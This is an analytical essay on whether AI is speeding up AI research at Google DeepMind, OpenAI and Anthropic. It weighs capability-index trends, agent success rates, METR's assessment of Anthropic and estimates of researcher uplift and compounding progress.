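The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the steady line, but Google DeepMind concluded there was no significant acceleration. A single high score is weak evidence against that conclusion. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 1 point a month, and individual models often land a few points above or below the line. If a model lands 5 points above it, the model could be unusually good, or the company's pace could have doubled five months earlier. Six months later the two explanations would be easy to tell apart, because a doubled pace would have put the company 11 points above the old line.

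The timing of releases makes such scores harder to interpret. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class in over seven months. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, 23 points above the previous model of that kind but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Leaving out the Flash models therefore makes the gain look like one big jump, when part of it arrived earlier.

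Google DeepMind's conclusion therefore seems reasonable for October 2026, but it could become outdated within two or three releases. It also doesn't show whether AI's research decisions are good. The company's pace could be steady because people still make nearly all the decisions, or because AI makes many of them about as well as people would.

### More work and more successes at OpenAI

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. The median researcher in mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By OpenAI's November update, the median was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

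These figures are rough measures of AI involvement. An agent that repeats the same mistake all night adds to the 3.1. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to 1.55.

Success rates come closer to measuring quality. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents, without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

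The time this saves depends on what happens when an agent fails. Suppose a task takes a person three hours. Handing it to an agent takes 50 minutes of that person's time to write the instructions and check the result, and if the agent fails, the person has to do the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Where OpenAI reported this rate | Person's average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks in March | 3 hours 9 minutes |
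| 25% | Code that serves models | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks in October | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1 hour 28 minutes |

With these assumptions, using an agent saves time only if it succeeds at least 28% of the time. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% would have turned a small loss of time into a useful saving for researchers, but would not have come close to doubling their speed. Researchers would also do better to keep writing the model-serving code themselves.

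The calculation assumes that people catch every failure. At a 46% success rate, 54 of every 100 results are failures. If checkers miss a tenth of those, about 5 wrong results inform later decisions. OpenAI's researchers have complained about the quality of AI's work, but their complaints don't include an error rate.

The uneven success rates also limit the overall gain. OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps, any of which can delay the rest. Suppose a project consists of three days of monitoring, three days of writing model-serving code and four days of other work. If agents took over all the monitoring, the project would still take seven days, making it only about 1.4 times as fast.

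OpenAI's method affects the figures too. In the September analysis, an AI system classified each task as a success or failure, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Those may well be the open-ended tasks, whose results are hardest to judge. Longer tasks also needed more help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Stepping in could mean restarting a stuck program or supplying the idea that made the experiment work, which have very different implications for research judgment.

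Success by this measure also doesn't mean that a task was worth doing, because an agent that flawlessly runs a pointless experiment still succeeds. OpenAI says that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal share of its agents' output. Its figures therefore mostly describe how well AI carries out decisions people have made.

There are some signs that this has helped. OpenAI's researchers are posting fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical support, and OpenAI is not aware that they have moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance has fallen at several teams' drop-in sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

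The amount of research activity is a poor guide to its value, as events in August show. OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted research on the model. In the following week, the compute going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, while the compute going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute, and that total use fell by only about 2%. But researchers had to give up their first choice of work. If the replacement experiments were half as valuable per chip, the total value of the research would have fallen by about 9%, much more than compute use did.

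OpenAI's November update lists lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed. Of these three outputs, only the index measures progress.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail. METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

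METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
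| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. At 1.1 times, it would have gained little more than a month of extra progress. The second row is a better guide than the confidence interval to how much the answer could change, because the interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis.

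METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case their scores may not be a good basis for judging its progress.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, the newest of which helped raise it from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, but that argument fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore detect a change of pace late, or mistake a change in release dates for one.

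Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use AI to write most of their code. Anthropic says that its Claude models write a "large majority" of the code it merges, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One company's index has risen steadily, while the other's rise has sped up. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the indices and methods differ, but it shows that readers can infer little about pace from the share of code that AI writes.

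### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

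If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic's pace would then have been about 1.18 times the old rate. Progress with AI would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as without it (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

This helps to reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period, so they could both be right.

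Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic's safety threshold involves a doubling of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

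Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

METR's judgment still deserves some weight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team saw a speed-up because it was looking for one. However, most, but not all, of the METR staff involved reached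 this judgment, and they had little direct evidence about open-ended work.

It is also unclear whether METR saw any good evidence on decision quality. METR's published list of what Anthropic shared includes data on training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of AI speed-up and staff interviews. Some of this may have covered research decisions, but nothing on the list is specifically a comparison of AI's choices with people's. That comparison would be useful because Anthropic had earlier found that when staff credited Mythos Preview with a discovery, the model had often carried out a person's approach.

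### How much faster researchers would have to be working

From a doubled pace of progress, Cotra infers a researcher uplift of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now. The first step is to work out how much faster algorithms must be improving if training compute grows no faster than before:

**speed-up in algorithms = (overall pace − compute's share) ÷ (1 − compute's share)**

Compute's share is the fraction of the old pace that came from larger training runs. If that share was a third, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before to double the overall pace, since (2 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 2.5. If it was half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, then squares both ends to allow for the compute that experiments need.

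An uplift of 10 is a bigger speedup than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. This table assumes that compute's share was a third and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

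| Overall pace | Speed-up in algorithms | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 times | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 times | 5.5 |
| 2.9 times | 3.85 times | 14.8 |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is thus consistent with either almost no uplift or a very large one. If AI caused only 80% of the increase in pace, and the rest also came from better algorithms, the uplift needed for a pace of 1.9 drops from 5.5 to about 3.4.

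Other estimates for Anthropic have been lower. In a Redwood Research post written before METR's assessment, Greenblatt thought even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either the uplift has grown very quickly since then, or Greenblatt underestimated it, or something other than AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

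Kwa's central estimate, based on an eightfold rise in code output, was about 2.5 for coding agents alone. By the same formula, reaching 5.5 would require AI to have made researchers nearly four times as productive at everything other than coding, including choosing what to try. That might be possible with the newer models Anthropic was using by October, but it would be a remarkable improvement in the part of the job where tests have found AI weakest.

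Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to the calculated figure. People tend to overestimate such gains, so this agreement offers only limited support. The staff's estimate is also far above what technical workers in general report. In METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier, and METR suspected that such answers were too high. Anthropic's staff do have better models and much more compute, so some of the difference is probably real.

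Cotra's calculation also isn't evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because that is one of its assumptions. If a new training method caused half the speed-up, the formula would still show researchers working several times faster. To test the explanation, someone would have to measure uplift separately and see whether it was large enough to produce the acceleration.

### Measuring a speed-up, explaining it and forecasting it

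A capability index can show that AI progress has accelerated without any data on research decisions. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years, with the pace increasing by 90% in April 2024.

Epoch AI notes that the early 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. AI did much less research work then than it does now, so AI making research decisions probably had little to do with the speed-up. A future change in training methods could double the pace again, and if it happened at a company with high AI involvement, people could easily credit AI by mistake.

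Suppose a company used to run 100 experiments a month and find 10 improvements, and now finds 20. Several different causes could produce that rise.

| What changed | Experiments | Hit rate | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs more experiments, which people still choose | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| AI chooses better experiments | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| People discover a training method that makes more ideas work | 100 | 20% | 20 |

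A capability index would show the same acceleration under all three explanations. Counting experiments would show whether the first is correct but wouldn't distinguish the other two. To do that, the company needs to compare AI's choices with people's over the same period, for example by choosing at random between them when they disagree.

Forecasts depend even more on this evidence. If the first explanation is correct, AI has doubled the company's pace while people choose the experiments. If the company then lets AI choose all 200 experiments and its hit rate is 6%, the company finds 12 improvements a month and loses most of the acceleration. If the hit rate is 12%, it finds 24 and speeds up further. A forecaster couldn't tell from the earlier record of progress which to expect.

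The first explanation seems to fit OpenAI best, since the company says people there still judge which ideas to pursue. Anyone who extrapolates from its current figures to a time when AI sets research directions is assuming that AI will set them about as well as people do.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Some researchers expect progress to keep getting faster, because better AI helps researchers build even better AI sooner, which speeds them up again. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds like this, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd thinks research there could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

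METR's assessment gives this view some support. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was or whether it covered research judgment. He also accepts that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

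One reason for doubt is that AI progress may have sped up on only some kinds of task. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured in 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most. A capability index could therefore rise twice as fast as before without AI's ability to choose a research direction improving any faster.

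How far this would limit compounding depends on which kind of task AI research is. Much of it is verifiable, such as making a training program faster or raising a score on a fixed problem. The best models already use compute more efficiently than human experts on problems like these. A company can also make some open-ended choices verifiable by testing many ideas at a small scale. But it can't test a year's research priorities or the design of its largest training run this way, because getting the results takes too long and uses too much compute.

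Those who expect compounding can reply that people could keep making the open-ended decisions while AI does everything else. Research could then speed up a lot, but not without limit. If researchers used to spend a tenth of their time deciding what to pursue and AI did the rest instantly, they would work at most ten times as fast. Any further speedup would require AI to take over the decisions too, or to help people make them faster.

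One year of faster progress is too little to show whether the acceleration will compound. Epoch AI's data for 2024 look like a single step up to a faster pace, and a compounding process could look much the same in its first year, but the two soon diverge. Anthropic will make six years' worth of progress in three years if its pace stays at twice the old rate, and fourteen years' worth if its pace doubles every year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old rate.

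If AI is much more involved in Anthropic's research by late 2027 than it is now, and METR again estimates the company's pace at close to 2, the case for rapid compounding will be weaker. A pace of 4 would strengthen the case considerably, especially if AI had taken over choosing research directions by then and its choices had done at least as well as people's in blind comparisons.
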